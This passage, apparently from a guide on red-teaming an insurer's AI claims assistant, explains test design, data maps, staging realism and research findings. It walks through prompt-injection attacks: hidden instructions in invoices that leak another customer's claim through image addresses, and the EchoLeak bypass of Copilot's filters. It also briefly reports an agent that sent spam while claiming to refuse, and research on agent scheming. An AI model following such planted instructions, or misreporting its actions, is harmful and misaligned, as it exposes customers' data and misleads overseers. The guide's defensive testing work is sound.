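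Disclosure can also steer testers towards what the developers already believe. OpenAI says that CAISI at first thought the two flaws it had found were unexploitable because of the product's built-in security measures. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that belief to OpenAI's engineers. In either version, people who knew about the protections initially underestimated a real weakness. The system card also records that both government teams attacked prototype safeguards with queries that OpenAI had provided. Anthropic regards such guidance as a benefit, because its documents directed testers to valuable areas so that they didn't have to search blindly. That benefit depends on the developer's list of dangers being complete, because testers who work through a list of prohibited requests are unlikely to find a danger that is missing from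 it.

Blind tests are also better for checking whether anyone would notice an attack. AISI worked with account bans disabled, so it could not test whether OpenAI would have stopped its attacks in time. OpenAI tested that separately by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. All the testers active on those days were queued for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. Because the traffic came only from red-teamers, the test did not measure how well the process picks out one attacker among thousands of ordinary users. The insurer could test this by letting blind testers work among its trial customers without warning the fraud team.

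A good result from a blind test proves little. If the insurer's testers find nothing in a week, someone else might still find a flaw with a year to look, a leaked system prompt or help from a former employee.

### What late access costs

Inside information is also less useful if it arrives after the design has settled. AISI faced this problem in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the institute test it, although comparable American organisations had access. Anthropic limited the model to approved partners and did not publicly explain the decision.

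Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. By October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the UK's AI minister (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The announcement did not list all the models, so it doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

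According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), a review after launch can still uncover problems, but its main drawback is that testers miss the period when the developer can change the safeguards before launch. The public may also wait longer for independent findings. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model earlier in 2026, AISI already had access and published its results six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

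How much a delay matters depends on what the testers would have found. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in a product already on the market within one business day, so late discovery can matter little if the repair is small. Restructuring the safeguards, as Anthropic did after a discovery by one of its testers, is likely to be much harder once customers depend on the product. The reports on Mythos 5.1 do not identify a flaw that AISI would have caught, so it is unknown how much the delay mattered in that case.

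The insurer could cause the same problem for itself by accident. If its lawyers don't approve the release of the system prompt until the last two days of the test, the testers will have almost no time to use it and the developers will have no time to act on the results. The contract should therefore list the items to be released, with a date for each.

### A sequence for the insurer

Starting blind and disclosing the design later would give the insurer most of the benefits of both approaches.

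In the first four days of a three-week test, the testers have ordinary customer accounts, with invented policies and claims. Every safeguard is on, including the one that suspends suspicious accounts. Senior management and the owner of the payments system know about the test, but the fraud team does not. The testers log each attempt, what blocked it, and whether anyone at the insurer reacted. They also write down what they think the system prompt contains and what the refund tool will accept. The insurer compares these notes with the real documents to see how much an outsider can work out in four days.

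On the fifth day the insurer hands over the system prompt, the tool definitions, the code, the data map and the filter settings. It also provides a copy of the application in which testers can switch off individual safeguards and nobody suspends their accounts. This phase takes most of the remaining time because it is likely to reveal most of the faults that developers can fix. An insurer that can run only one phase should choose this one.

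The testers will probably find more in this phase, but the insurer should not attribute the whole increase to disclosure, since the testers have also had more practice with the assistant and more days to attack it. If there are six testers, the insurer could withhold the system prompt and safeguards from two of them throughout as a comparison. The comparison would be rough because, with so few people, one unusually talented tester could account for the difference.

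In the last few days, the team checks which findings depend on inside knowledge. It first repeats each attack from an ordinary customer account with every safeguard on. A tester who has not read the documents then receives only the goal, such as obtaining a refund of more than £200, and has a day to reach it. The table shows how the insurer could interpret the results.

| Result of the check | Example | What the insurer should do |
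|---|---|---|
| The attack works from a customer account, and the blind tester also finds it | An invoice claims that a handler has approved the refund | Fix it before launch, because an outsider could do it on the first day |
| The attack works from a customer account, but the blind tester does not find it | An injection uses the exact wording of the refund rule | Fix it, because a leaked prompt or a former employee could supply the missing knowledge |
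| The attack works only with a safeguard switched off | The input filter blocks a crude request that the model would otherwise follow | Record that the defence depends on this filter, and repeat the attack whenever the filter changes |

The team has to repeat each attack many times before dismissing it. An attack that succeeds 6 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of failing ten times in a row. Fifty repetitions would reduce the chance of missing it to about 5 per cent.

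The log should also show how many blocked messages it took to develop each attack. If an attack took 300 blocked messages and the insurer suspends an account after 20, a customer would struggle to develop it on the live assistant. Suspending accounts is only partial protection, because an attacker can practise on a different system. AISI first worked against an older OpenAI model with earlier safeguards, and the seven universal attacks it found also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. Suspension also wouldn't stop a dishonest garage that plants an instruction in an invoice, because the garage has no customer account.

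## What must testers know about data access and permissions?

Testers need to know what an application can read and do, because the damage an attack can cause depends on both. Suppose a dishonest garage hides the same instruction in invoices it sends to two insurers whose assistants run on the same model. If one assistant can read only the invoice and the public policy documents, the worst result is a misleading answer. If the other can read every customer's claim and pay refunds, the instruction could expose medical details or move money.

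### What a data map records

A data map lists every source an application reads. For each source, it records who can write to it and whose access rights the application uses to read it. It also lists the exits, which are the routes by which information can leave the system. The Japan AI Safety Institute has red teams gather much of the raw material during planning, including the data the system handles, the sources the model consults, how the system uses the output and which filters are in place. A map for the claims assistant might begin like this:

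| Source | Who can write to it | Whose access rights the assistant uses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | The insurer's product team | None needed, because the documents are public |
| Claims database | Claims handlers, and customers through the claim form | A service account that can read every claim |
| Attachments, such as invoices and witness statements | Customers, garages and other drivers | The same service account |
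| Claims handlers' notes | Claims handlers | The same service account |
| Earlier messages in the conversation | The customer and the assistant | The signed-in customer's |

The map shows three main ways data can leave the application. It can leave in the reply on the customer's screen, through any image that the customer's browser loads from an outside website while displaying the reply, or in the transcript that a claims handler opens when a customer asks for a human. The application also sends every request to the model's provider, and the insurer's contract with the provider should cover this transfer.

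Access rights deserve the most care. A service account is an identity that belongs to software instead of a person, and developers often give it broad rights so that one connection can serve every customer. A customer may be entitled to see one claim while the assistant's service account can open 400,000, so some component has to determine on every request what that customer may see. Testers should ask for a database export of the account's actual permissions instead of relying on the design documents.

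Information can also resurface later. A scheme from the Japan Network Security Association (JNSA) separates users' conversations from an application's other data and records whether each feeds retrieval or training. It also records whether answers based on the training data could reach one account, one organisation or everyone who uses the service. If the insurer added finished chats to its retrieval store, one customer's question could retrieve a message typed by another, and the map would need another row.

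### From the map to attack paths

A tester uses the map to find attack paths by linking a place where an outsider can write, a private data source and a way to send data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says similar attacks have already appeared in a dozen products.

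On the insurer's map, outsiders can write in three places: the claim form, the attachments and the conversation. Four sources hold private information, which can leave through three main exits, so there are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 candidate paths. Many can be ruled out quickly, because an attack requires the hostile text and the private data to reach the model in the same conversation, and the exit to lead to the attacker. A customer who tricks the assistant into showing her own claim on her own screen harms nobody. But if text in a garage's invoice gets the model to put her bank details into the web address of an outside image, her browser sends those details to whoever runs the image's website.

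Listing the paths also helps the developers. If the insurer stopped its web page from loading outside images, that one change would remove 12 of the 36 paths.

Some attacks don't need a source of private data. A claimant can get an undue refund with only a place to write and a tool that issues refunds. The tester should also draw a path from each place where outsiders can write to each tool that changes something.

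### One claimant's invoice and another's record

Daniel and Priya are both customers of the insurer. Daniel uploads a repair invoice with faint text that instructs the model to look up Priya's claim and summarise it. He then asks the assistant about his own repair. Retrieval fetches the invoice, and the model follows the faint text by outputting a request to the lookup tool with Priya's claim number.

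If the only safeguard is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to discuss other people's claims, the hidden instruction can override it. The lookup tool then uses the service account, which is allowed to read Priya's claim, so the database returns it. Better wording in the system prompt might reduce the attack's success rate from one attempt in 20 to one in 200, but Daniel could still succeed by repeating the attack.

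A check in the lookup tool's code would stop him by taking the customer's identity from the login session and comparing it with the claim's owner before querying the database. The request fails whatever the invoice contains, because the model's output can't change who is logged in. Testers should still read the code, since a small mistake can undo the protection. If the tool accepts a customer number as an input, the model supplies that number, and an injection can make it supply Priya's. The check then compares Priya's claim with Priya's number and approves the request.

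Retrieval needs its own check. If all customers' attachments share one search index and the code doesn't limit each search to the signed-in customer's files, Daniel could get Priya's medical report without an injection. His question about a whiplash injury at a certain roundabout could fetch the report because it is the closest match.

Permission checks control who may see data, but they don't control whose instructions the model follows. Suppose Daniel and Priya collided, and the insurer files Daniel's witness statement under Priya's claim. The statement contains hidden instructions to put Priya's injury details into the address of an image on Daniel's website, so that loading the image sends him the details. When Priya asks about her claim, the assistant retrieves the statement and the model reads those instructions. Every permission check passes, because Priya is entitled to see everything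 the assistant reads. To stop this attack reliably, the insurer has to block outside images. The danger would be greater if claims handlers used the same assistant, since a handler can open any claim.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attack much like Daniel's witness statement worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. In the Aim Labs report that Willison discusses, Itay Ravia (2025) describes how a single email from outside a company could make Copilot send out confidential information without the employee clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

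The researchers attacked through the employee's mailbox, since anyone can send an email. They wrote a long message with sections on many ordinary workplace topics, so that retrieval would fetch it for many different questions. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

The private sources were the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats that Copilot could search on the employee's behalf. To get data out, the researchers had to bypass two protections. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its replies, but it missed links in a less common format. The researchers used that format for an image, which a browser fetches automatically. Microsoft's page allowed images only from a list of approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content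 from any other address on request, so the researchers could send the data out through it.

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls this the first real-world exploit of its kind against an LLM system in production. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

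A data map would have pointed a tester to EchoLeak by showing that strangers can write to the mailbox, that Copilot reads the mailbox alongside confidential files, and that the browser loads images from approved addresses. A test confined to the chat window could not have found the whole attack, because only employees can type there and the hostile text came by email. Aim Labs found the attack without Microsoft's internal documents and without knowing how Copilot's retrieval engine worked. But Ravia describes a tedious search through the approved services, which a briefing from Microsoft might have shortened.

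### Asana and Lenovo

In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, took a new connector for AI tools offline after finding a bug that could have shown one customer organisation's data to users at another. This was a simpler problem, a failure of tenant isolation (the separation between customers who share a system), and it did not depend on an injection. The important access detail was how the connector decided which organisation's data each request could reach. A tester with one account might have seen another customer's project without recognising it as such. With accounts in two organisations and distinctive records in each, even a chat-only test would have had a reasonable chance of revealing the leak, provided it triggered the bug.

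In August 2025, Cybernews researchers reported that they had got Lenovo's customer support chatbot to include web page code in a reply. When a human support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser could run the code and send the attacker the agent's session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in. A data map that listed staff screens among the places where replies appear would have led a tester to check those screens. The researchers started from the public chat window, so a chat-only test could find this flaw, but a tester who saw only the customer's screen might have dismissed the stray code as a formatting fault.

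### Test accounts and planted records

Testers have to log in as different people to find out whether permissions work. The Japan AI Safety Institute includes issuing IDs and granting access rights in the preparation for an exercise. For the claims assistant, six accounts would cover most of the map:

- two customers with unrelated claims
- a driver involved in one of those customers' accidents
- a garage that submits invoices
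- a claims handler
- a customer whose policy has ended.

The two customers with unrelated claims are the most useful pair. They have the same role, so any difference in what they can see should depend only on who owns the record. An administrator's account is a poor choice for this test because an administrator may read everything, so testers would not notice a missing check.

Before the test, the insurer should write down what each account should be able to read from each source. Six accounts and five sources make 30 combinations. The assistant should allow access in some of them, because refusing to show Priya her own claim is also a failure.

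Testers can make leaks easy to recognise by planting invented records with details that occur nowhere else, such as a randomly chosen claim number and an accident caused by an escaped peacock. If the assistant mentions the peacock to Daniel, testers know the model didn't make it up. Using a different marker in each source lets testers trace where a leak began. They should search the tool results, logs and outgoing network requests as well as the replies, since data hidden in an image's address may never appear on screen. It helps to plant both kinds of detail, because a search for the exact claim number would miss an encoded version, while the peacock might still be recognisable after paraphrasing or translation.

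With planted records, the insurer can quantify the results of IMDA's leakage tests. These measure which types of sensitive data an application leaks and how often, how easily a tester can elicit them, and whether the application is so cautious that it stops being helpful. The insurer could make 100 attempts for each type of data, such as bank details or medical facts, first with plain questions and then with disguised ones. Three leaks in 100 plain questions would be more worrying than three in 100 elaborate attacks, because an ordinary customer could cause a leak by accident with a plain question.

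IMDA suggests taking prompt variations and ways of detecting leaks from public tools, but the insurer has to supply the sensitive data. IMDA's overview lists the filters and the system prompt as the components to test for leakage. The insurer should also test the permission checks in retrieval and in the lookup tool, because only those checks can reliably stop Daniel from seeing Priya's claim.

### Japan's exercise on a retrieval system

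The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) revised its guide in 2025 after red-teaming an application that used retrieval to answer employees' questions about security work from an internal knowledge base. Employees were already using the application, so this was not a pre-launch test. The annex sets out the method in 15 steps, and the Japanese edition, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), includes a final report on the results.

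Steps 1 to 5 cover preparation. The organisation forms a team, collects information about the system, arranges accounts and access rights, and agrees whom to contact if something breaks. It may also ask for monitoring to be switched off or for staff to ignore alerts.

Step 6 produces the risk scenarios. The team traced how a question and the retrieved passages reached the model, and named internal know-how and personal information as the things to protect. It then assumed that the knowledge base contained confidential document S, which an employee had added by mistake, and poisoned document X, which an attacker had planted. According to the report, the team set these conditions so that attacks could succeed.

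The team wrote seven risk scenarios and rated each for impact and feasibility. In one scenario, users could use the assistant to reach documents they had no right to read. The team rated its impact high but its feasibility low because the environment did not manage access rights, and they decided not to test it.

In Step 7, the team turned each risk into three attack scenarios. The 21 scenarios include three for the risk that the team later left out.

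In **Step 8**, the team carried out the attacks. It tested the model on its own with about 10,000 attack prompts. It ran 100 procedures against the whole application: 61 of the 70 it had written, 12 that it had modified or extended, and 27 new ones. Six succeeded and a seventh possibly did. Two of those seven were new procedures, and one of them produced the only sign that the system prompt might leak.

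In steps 9 and 10, testers log their attacks and take screenshots of successful ones. Afterwards, the organisation deletes the temporary accounts and restores any settings it changed.

In **steps 11 to 13**, the team analysed and reported the results. They grouped the seven findings into three weaknesses: prompt injection, poor filtering of confidential documents and possible leakage of the system prompt. Two procedures exposed confidential documents through simple requests, one for summaries of documents with confidentiality markings and the other for documents with unusual security settings. The final report rates the poor filtering medium for both impact and feasibility, although in step 6 the team had rated the corresponding scenario, in which an administrator uploads a restricted document, high for both.

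Steps 14 and 15 cover repairs and follow-up. Suggested repairs include scanning documents for confidentiality markings on upload and checking each user's rights before showing a document. The organisation then confirms that the repairs work, if necessary by red-teaming again.

The exercise is a good model for planting a confidential document, but it didn't test the insurer's most important question, which is whether an attacker can bypass document permissions. The system had no such permissions, so any user could potentially read whatever someone had uploaded. The claims assistant depends on permissions to separate Daniel's records from Priya's, so the insurer should run the scenario that the Japanese team omitted.

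The results also provide little evidence about indirect prompt injection. The one success listed under the poisoned-document scenario was a request that revealed documents' confidentiality levels. AISI Japan lists no success in which document X changed an answer. It also found that encoded text could get past the application's output filter, and a simple search for a planted record's marker would miss that text too.

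### Synthetic or real customer data?

The insurer can fill its test environment with invented customers or copy the records of real ones. In real records, some customers appear twice, scanned letters end up under the wrong claim, and a handler's note may contain someone else's phone number. Invented records usually have only the faults that somebody thought to include. The Japanese team assumed that an employee had added a confidential document by mistake, but only inspecting the real knowledge base could show whether anyone had.

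When testers use real records, every successful attack is a real disclosure. A tester may read a stranger's medical report, the model's provider may receive it, and the screenshots testers keep as evidence are further copies.

Data protection law is another reason to use invented data. In the UK and the EU, organisations can generally use personal data only for the purposes they collected it for, or compatible ones, and can use only what those purposes require. The rules for health information are stricter. The insurer's customers supplied their medical details so that it could settle their claims, so the insurer would struggle to justify giving those details to a testing firm if invented ones would do. Replacing names with codes may not solve the problem, because someone who knows about an accident could still recognise the person involved.

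Invented customers are therefore better for most attacks, provided their records resemble the real ones. The insurer should copy the real fields, permission settings and typical number of attachments per claim, then add faults such as a misfiled letter and a duplicate customer. A language model can write the letters, but claims handlers should check them because generated letters may be much tidier than what customers send.

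The insurer's own staff can look for faults in its real records without attacking anything, by searching for confidentiality markings or for attachments that name a different customer from the claim they are filed under. They can also compare the live permission settings with those in the test environment. Shortly before launch, testers can log in to the live system as two invented customers and try to reach one customer's planted record from the other's account. They should agree beforehand to stop and report it if a real customer's data appears.

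## How closely must staging match production?

Staging should match production in every way that could affect whether an attack works. It can't match completely, because the insurer built it to keep attacks away from real customers and money. For each difference, the launch team should know whether it makes the assistant look safer or more dangerous than it will be in production.

### The three environments

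The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes three environments for red-teaming. Developers build the system in the development environment. They check it for defects in the staging environment, under conditions similar to live use. Real users use the system in production, which the institute calls the in-operation environment.

A red team can choose an environment for each component. In the institute's worked example, the application runs in the development environment, while the model and one of the databases are outside services. The insurer's staging copy would also send its requests to the provider's live model, so the provider's terms apply to the tests. The institute advises against flooding a commercial service with queries if the licence limits their number.

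The main argument for testing in production is that it avoids errors introduced by an inaccurate copy. The institute cautions that attack traffic can slow the service for customers and set off the live defences, so the team may have to warn staff or suspend some protections. Hostile messages could also make an application worse if it learns from its users' conversations, so the team should find out beforehand whether it can restore the earlier state. Where live testing is too difficult, the institute accepts testing in staging or development, but warns that the results may differ from those in production. The size and direction of the difference depend on what the copy leaves out.

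A test in production can also be unrealistic if the team suspends the input filter and silences the alarms first, because real attackers will face both.

Shortly before launch, the insurer can install the assistant on its live servers without opening it to customers. Attacks on it then can't slow the assistant for customers, because none are using it yet. But the claims database and payments system behind it are already in daily use, so a successful attack could still disclose a real record or move real money. Most attacks therefore still belong in staging.

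NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), a companion to its AI risk management framework, warns that tests before deployment may not match how people will use the system. Results from laboratory conditions or benchmark datasets may not carry over to real use. Starting tests after the safeguards are in place, as IMDA recommends, reduces one part of this problem because testers then work with the same application as its users.

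### What each difference does to the results

The table lists nine common differences between staging and production. The last column gives the likely effect on the risk that testers measure.

| Difference in staging | Error it causes | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model is an older version | An attack may work on one version and fail on the other | Too low or too high |
| The system prompt is a draft | A rule added or deleted before launch changes which requests the model refuses | Too low or too high |
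| The provider's own filters have different settings for the test account | Stricter filters block attacks that would get through in production; looser ones admit attacks that would fail | Too low with stricter filters, too high with looser ones |
| The document store is empty | The assistant has nothing to leak, and retrieval has no forged invoice to fetch | Too low |
| A stub, which is a dummy that returns a fixed reply, replaces the refund tool | A stub that approves everything hides the real tool's checks; one that always returns an error may end an attack early | Too high if it approves, too low if it returns errors |
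| Rate limits and account blocking are off | Testers can make thousands of attempts from one account | Too high |
| Every test starts without memory of earlier sessions | Attacks that build up over several visits cannot work | Too low |
| Monitoring is off | Nobody interrupts an attack | Too high, and detection remains untested |
| Testers see plain text instead of the customer's web page | No browser loads an outside image or runs code in a reply, so flaws like those in Copilot and Lenovo's chatbot stay hidden | Too low |

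Differences between staging and production can hide some risks and exaggerate others, and these errors do not cancel out. An empty document store will cause testers to miss leaks, while disabled rate limits will lead them to overestimate how easily an attacker could get a refund.

The insurer can sometimes correct for a difference between staging and production by calculation. Suppose one attempt in 100 produces an undue refund. If account blocking is off in staging, testers who make 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If production suspends an account after 20 attempts, an attacker with one account has only an 18 per cent chance. With five accounts the chance rises to 63 per cent, so the insurer also needs to know how easily one person could obtain five accounts. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the insurer does not link the accounts.

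No such correction is possible for an empty document store, because testers who find no leaks in it learn nothing about how often a full one would leak.

### Retrieved documents and the model's answers

Differences in the system around a model can also change how the model itself behaves. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, they fetched five paragraphs from English Wikipedia for each question and told the model to answer from them. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

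Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, which had refused almost everything without it, went from 0.3 per cent unsafe answers to 9.2 per cent. The number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16.

Only 5.3 per cent of the sets of Wikipedia paragraphs contained harmful information, and Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time even when the paragraphs were safe, so the source material cannot account for all the unsafe answers. The model sometimes used harmless material for a harmful purpose, for example by drawing on a passage about police tracking vehicles to give advice on avoiding pursuit. It also added information from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training had not prepared the models for summarising sources, but they did not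 test this.

The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave few unsafe answers in either condition. Gemma-7B also appeared safe with retrieval, but mainly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22 per cent of a separate set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given.

The researchers then tried automated attacks guided by the model's gradients. Attacks developed without retrieval usually worked when retrieval was off, but most failed when it was on. Developing them with documents in place helped, but adding the attack text to a question changed which documents the system fetched. Testing the model without retrieval would therefore have missed the plain questions that retrieval made dangerous and reported attacks that retrieval disrupted.

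A later experiment produced partly conflicting results on harmless documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose which documents to supply instead of using a search to retrieve them. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated harmless documents. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges rated it unsafe.

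All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer. When the documents were on the topic but did not contain the answer, three models responded unsafely about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 was slightly worse than without documents, and Qwen-2.5 was clearly worse. The models were safest with unrelated documents, partly because they replied that the documents did not contain the information.

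Given that last result, a team that hurriedly fills the staging document store with placeholder text or a few recipes may make the assistant look safer than it would with no documents at all. The insurer's store needs policies, invoices and medical letters on the subjects that customers and attackers will ask about, even if every customer in them is invented.

Neither experiment predicts the insurer's own failure rate. Both used general harmful questions, such as how to make malware or weapons, and neither measured refunds or leaked claims. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also ran their test only once and left out commercial models. Still, the two experiments together give good reason to run every attack with retrieval on and a realistic set of documents to retrieve from.

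### The same model in a browser

Tools can change a model's behaviour even more. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when controlling a web browser. The conference version, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, describes a test set of 100 harmful behaviours on synthetic and real websites.

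*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12 per cent of the time in a chat setting. When the same model ran as a browser agent, the success rate was 74 per cent for direct requests and 100 per cent when the researchers combined several attacks. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are out of date.

The survey also covers two comparisons from 2025. Chiang and colleagues found that a model refused every malicious task on its own, but a web agent built on it did not refuse 46.6 per cent of them. Saha and colleagues found that placing a model inside a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average. Newer models may have closed some of this gap. The insurer can measure the gap for its own model by sending the same 50 requests to the model alone and to the complete assistant.

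The test must check what the assistant does as well as what it writes. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a browser agent that submitted spam, then said in its final reply that it could not help with that. Testers who read only the replies would have recorded a successful refusal. The insurer's testers should check the refund tool's log before deciding that an attack failed.

Attempts and completed actions also need separate counts. *SafeArena* (2025) sorts an agent's behaviour into immediate refusal, delayed refusal, failed attempt and success. A GPT-4o agent completed 34.7 per cent of the paper's 250 harmful tasks, and most of the agents tested attempted a substantial number of them.

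Short tests can also miss problems that appear only in long conversations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 safety benchmarks, cites an experiment in which refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70 per cent once the input passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Applications often summarise a conversation when it grows too long, and the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". None of the 40 benchmarks tested for this. The insurer could test for it by continuing a conversation until the assistant summarises it, then asking for a refund that needs a handler's approval.

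### Simulated tools and live ones

Researchers often simulate tools because real ones are slow to set up and can do damage. In ToolEmu, a test from 2023, a language model generated the tools' replies. The ToolEmu paper reports that even the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time, and that 68.8 per cent of the failures the test identified would be real-world risks. Nearly a third were false alarms. The 68.8 per cent figure also excludes any real failures that the simulation never produced, so it doesn't measure how much a simulated test misses.

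Most benchmarks still rely on simulation. Of the 40 in the review, 34 used sandboxes, meaning closed test settings, and only five used live services or real software in isolated containers. Li and colleagues conclude that an environment's realism systematically affects how safe an agent appears. In OpenAgentSafety, which they consider the most realistic of the tests, agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 per cent of the tasks that gave them an opportunity, even when the user's request was harmless. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and definitions of failure, so the high figure cannot be attributed to realism alone. A fairer comparison would run the same attacks on the same agent with simulated tools and then with live ones.

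One experiment in the review did change a single part of the environment. Hopman and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues goals its operators did not give it. Removing one tool reduced the scheming rate from 59 per cent to 3 per cent. The insurer's assistant has a much simpler job, but the result is a reason not to leave the refund tool out of staging altogether, because the model might then never try something it would try in production.

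More tests cannot make up for a part missing from staging. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) describes a developer who claims an agent is safe on real accounts because it performed well with sandboxed tools. The developer has no evidence that the permission checks would contain the agent's authority over a real account, and running more scenarios would not provide it. Similarly, the insurer could run 10,000 more attacks on a stub and learn nothing about the code that enforces its £200 limit.

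The insurer should therefore put the dummy part as far along the chain as possible. It can run the refund tool's real code, with the real limit and identity check, and replace only the final transfer to the bank. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends two sandboxes, one to measure whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and another to measure whether it can be made to bypass the checks around its tools. A complete stub is enough for the first sandbox, but the second needs the real checks.

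Testers can use live services without involving real customers. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) compares the environments of several agent safety tests. They range from ConVerse, where language models simulate both the user's environment and an outside agent, to LivePI, which runs a real agent with working email, chat, web pages and a digital wallet, all under the testers' control. The insurer could copy LivePI's setup with a real mailbox for invoices, a real web page and a bank account of its own to receive test refunds.

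### Why financial institutions test live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial institutions, including banks and insurers, since January 2025. It requires the most important institutions, which supervisors select, to carry out threat-led penetration testing on the live production systems behind critical or important functions, normally at least every three years.

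TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published in 2018, describes how to run such a test. Specialists first study who might attack the institution and how. A red team then imitates those attackers for several weeks. A small control team inside the institution can stop the test, but the staff who defend the systems don't know about it. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the attack together.

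One reason to test on live systems is that the test covers people as well as software. A staging environment normally has no security staff on duty, so testing there cannot show whether they would notice an overnight attack. For the claims assistant, a live test can check whether someone sees the alert when a customer requests her ninth refund and knows how to switch off the refund tool.

Live systems also contain faults that nobody thought to copy into staging, such as a former contractor's login or a service account whose rights somebody widened during an emergency. These faults are more likely in the older systems behind the assistant, including the claims database and payments, than in the assistant itself, which is new and has had little time to accumulate them.

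The method as a whole transfers less well to language models. A penetration tester may need to break in only once to prove that a route exists, but an attack on a language model may work 6 per cent of the time, and testers may need 100 or more attempts to estimate that rate. If each success in production pays out money or discloses a record, those attempts would cause several real incidents. The insurer should measure success rates in staging and use production to check that the staging results are accurate.

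### A minimum for the insurer

The insurer needs a record of the configuration, a comparison between staging and the release version, and a few safe tests in production.

The configuration record lists everything in the table of differences as it stood during the test. It should include the exact model version, the settings sent with each request, a dated copy of the document store, the number of passages fetched for each question, the full text of the system prompt, and the permissions of the service account. It should also note which tools were stubs and which protections were off. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks red teams to collect details of the deployment environment and the model's connection settings. It also recommends passing manual attacks through a proxy, a program between the tester and the application that stores every message. After a repair, the team can use these records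 to repeat the attack and check that it no longer works.

The insurer should record the staging configuration with each finding. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that controlled and live evaluations complement each other, and that any claim should state the environment it came from. For example, "3 of 400 forged invoices produced a refund above £200 in staging, with 2,000 invented claims in the store and account blocking turned off" is a better finding than "the assistant resists forged invoices", which is too broad.

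Before launch, the team compares this record with the configuration it is about to release. A program can compare most of the settings automatically, but probably not the provider's filters, which the insurer may not be able to see. The insurer should ask the provider whether the test and live accounts have the same filter settings. If the team finds a difference, it repeats the attacks that the difference could affect. For a new filter threshold, the team repeats the attacks that the filter blocked or nearly blocked, and for a new model version, it repeats all of them.

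Staging and production can behave differently even when their settings appear to match, so the team should also send the same prompts to both. Because the model's wording varies, it should compare rates instead of individual replies. Suppose a harmless test injection in an invoice worked 30 per cent of the time in staging. If it works in 4 of 20 attempts in production, the difference could easily be chance, since a result that low would occur about one time in four. If it fails in all 20, the probability of that happening by chance is below one in 1,000, and something is different. The team should find out what, even though the result looks like good news, because the invoice may never have reached the model.

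The last tests run in production, with invented customers, before real customers have access. They should include checking whether one invented customer can read a record planted for another, along with the following five checks.

| Safe test in production | What it checks | How it avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a refund of £201 | Whether the live refund tool enforces its limit | Any payment goes to an account the insurer owns |
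| Upload an invoice with a hidden instruction to end the reply with the word "marmalade" | Whether text in a document can still direct the model | The instruction is harmless |
| Get the assistant to include an outside image in a reply | Whether the live web page loads it | The insurer owns the image's website, and the address contains no customer data |
| Send messages that the filter should block until the account is suspended | Whether account blocking is on, and at what point it acts | The account belongs to an invented customer |
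| Trigger one fraud alert without warning the fraud team | Whether anyone responds, and how quickly | A manager who knows about the test can call it off |

Before any exercise, the team should agree who can stop the tests, what would make them stop, and how to undo any changes, as the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends. Attacks should stay in staging if they flood the system, delete records or write to a store used to answer real customers' questions. Testers also need to remove the forged invoice afterwards, because it may add "marmalade" to the end of a reply to a real customer who asks about a windscreen.

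## Can a realistic test environment cause harm, or be recognised as a test?

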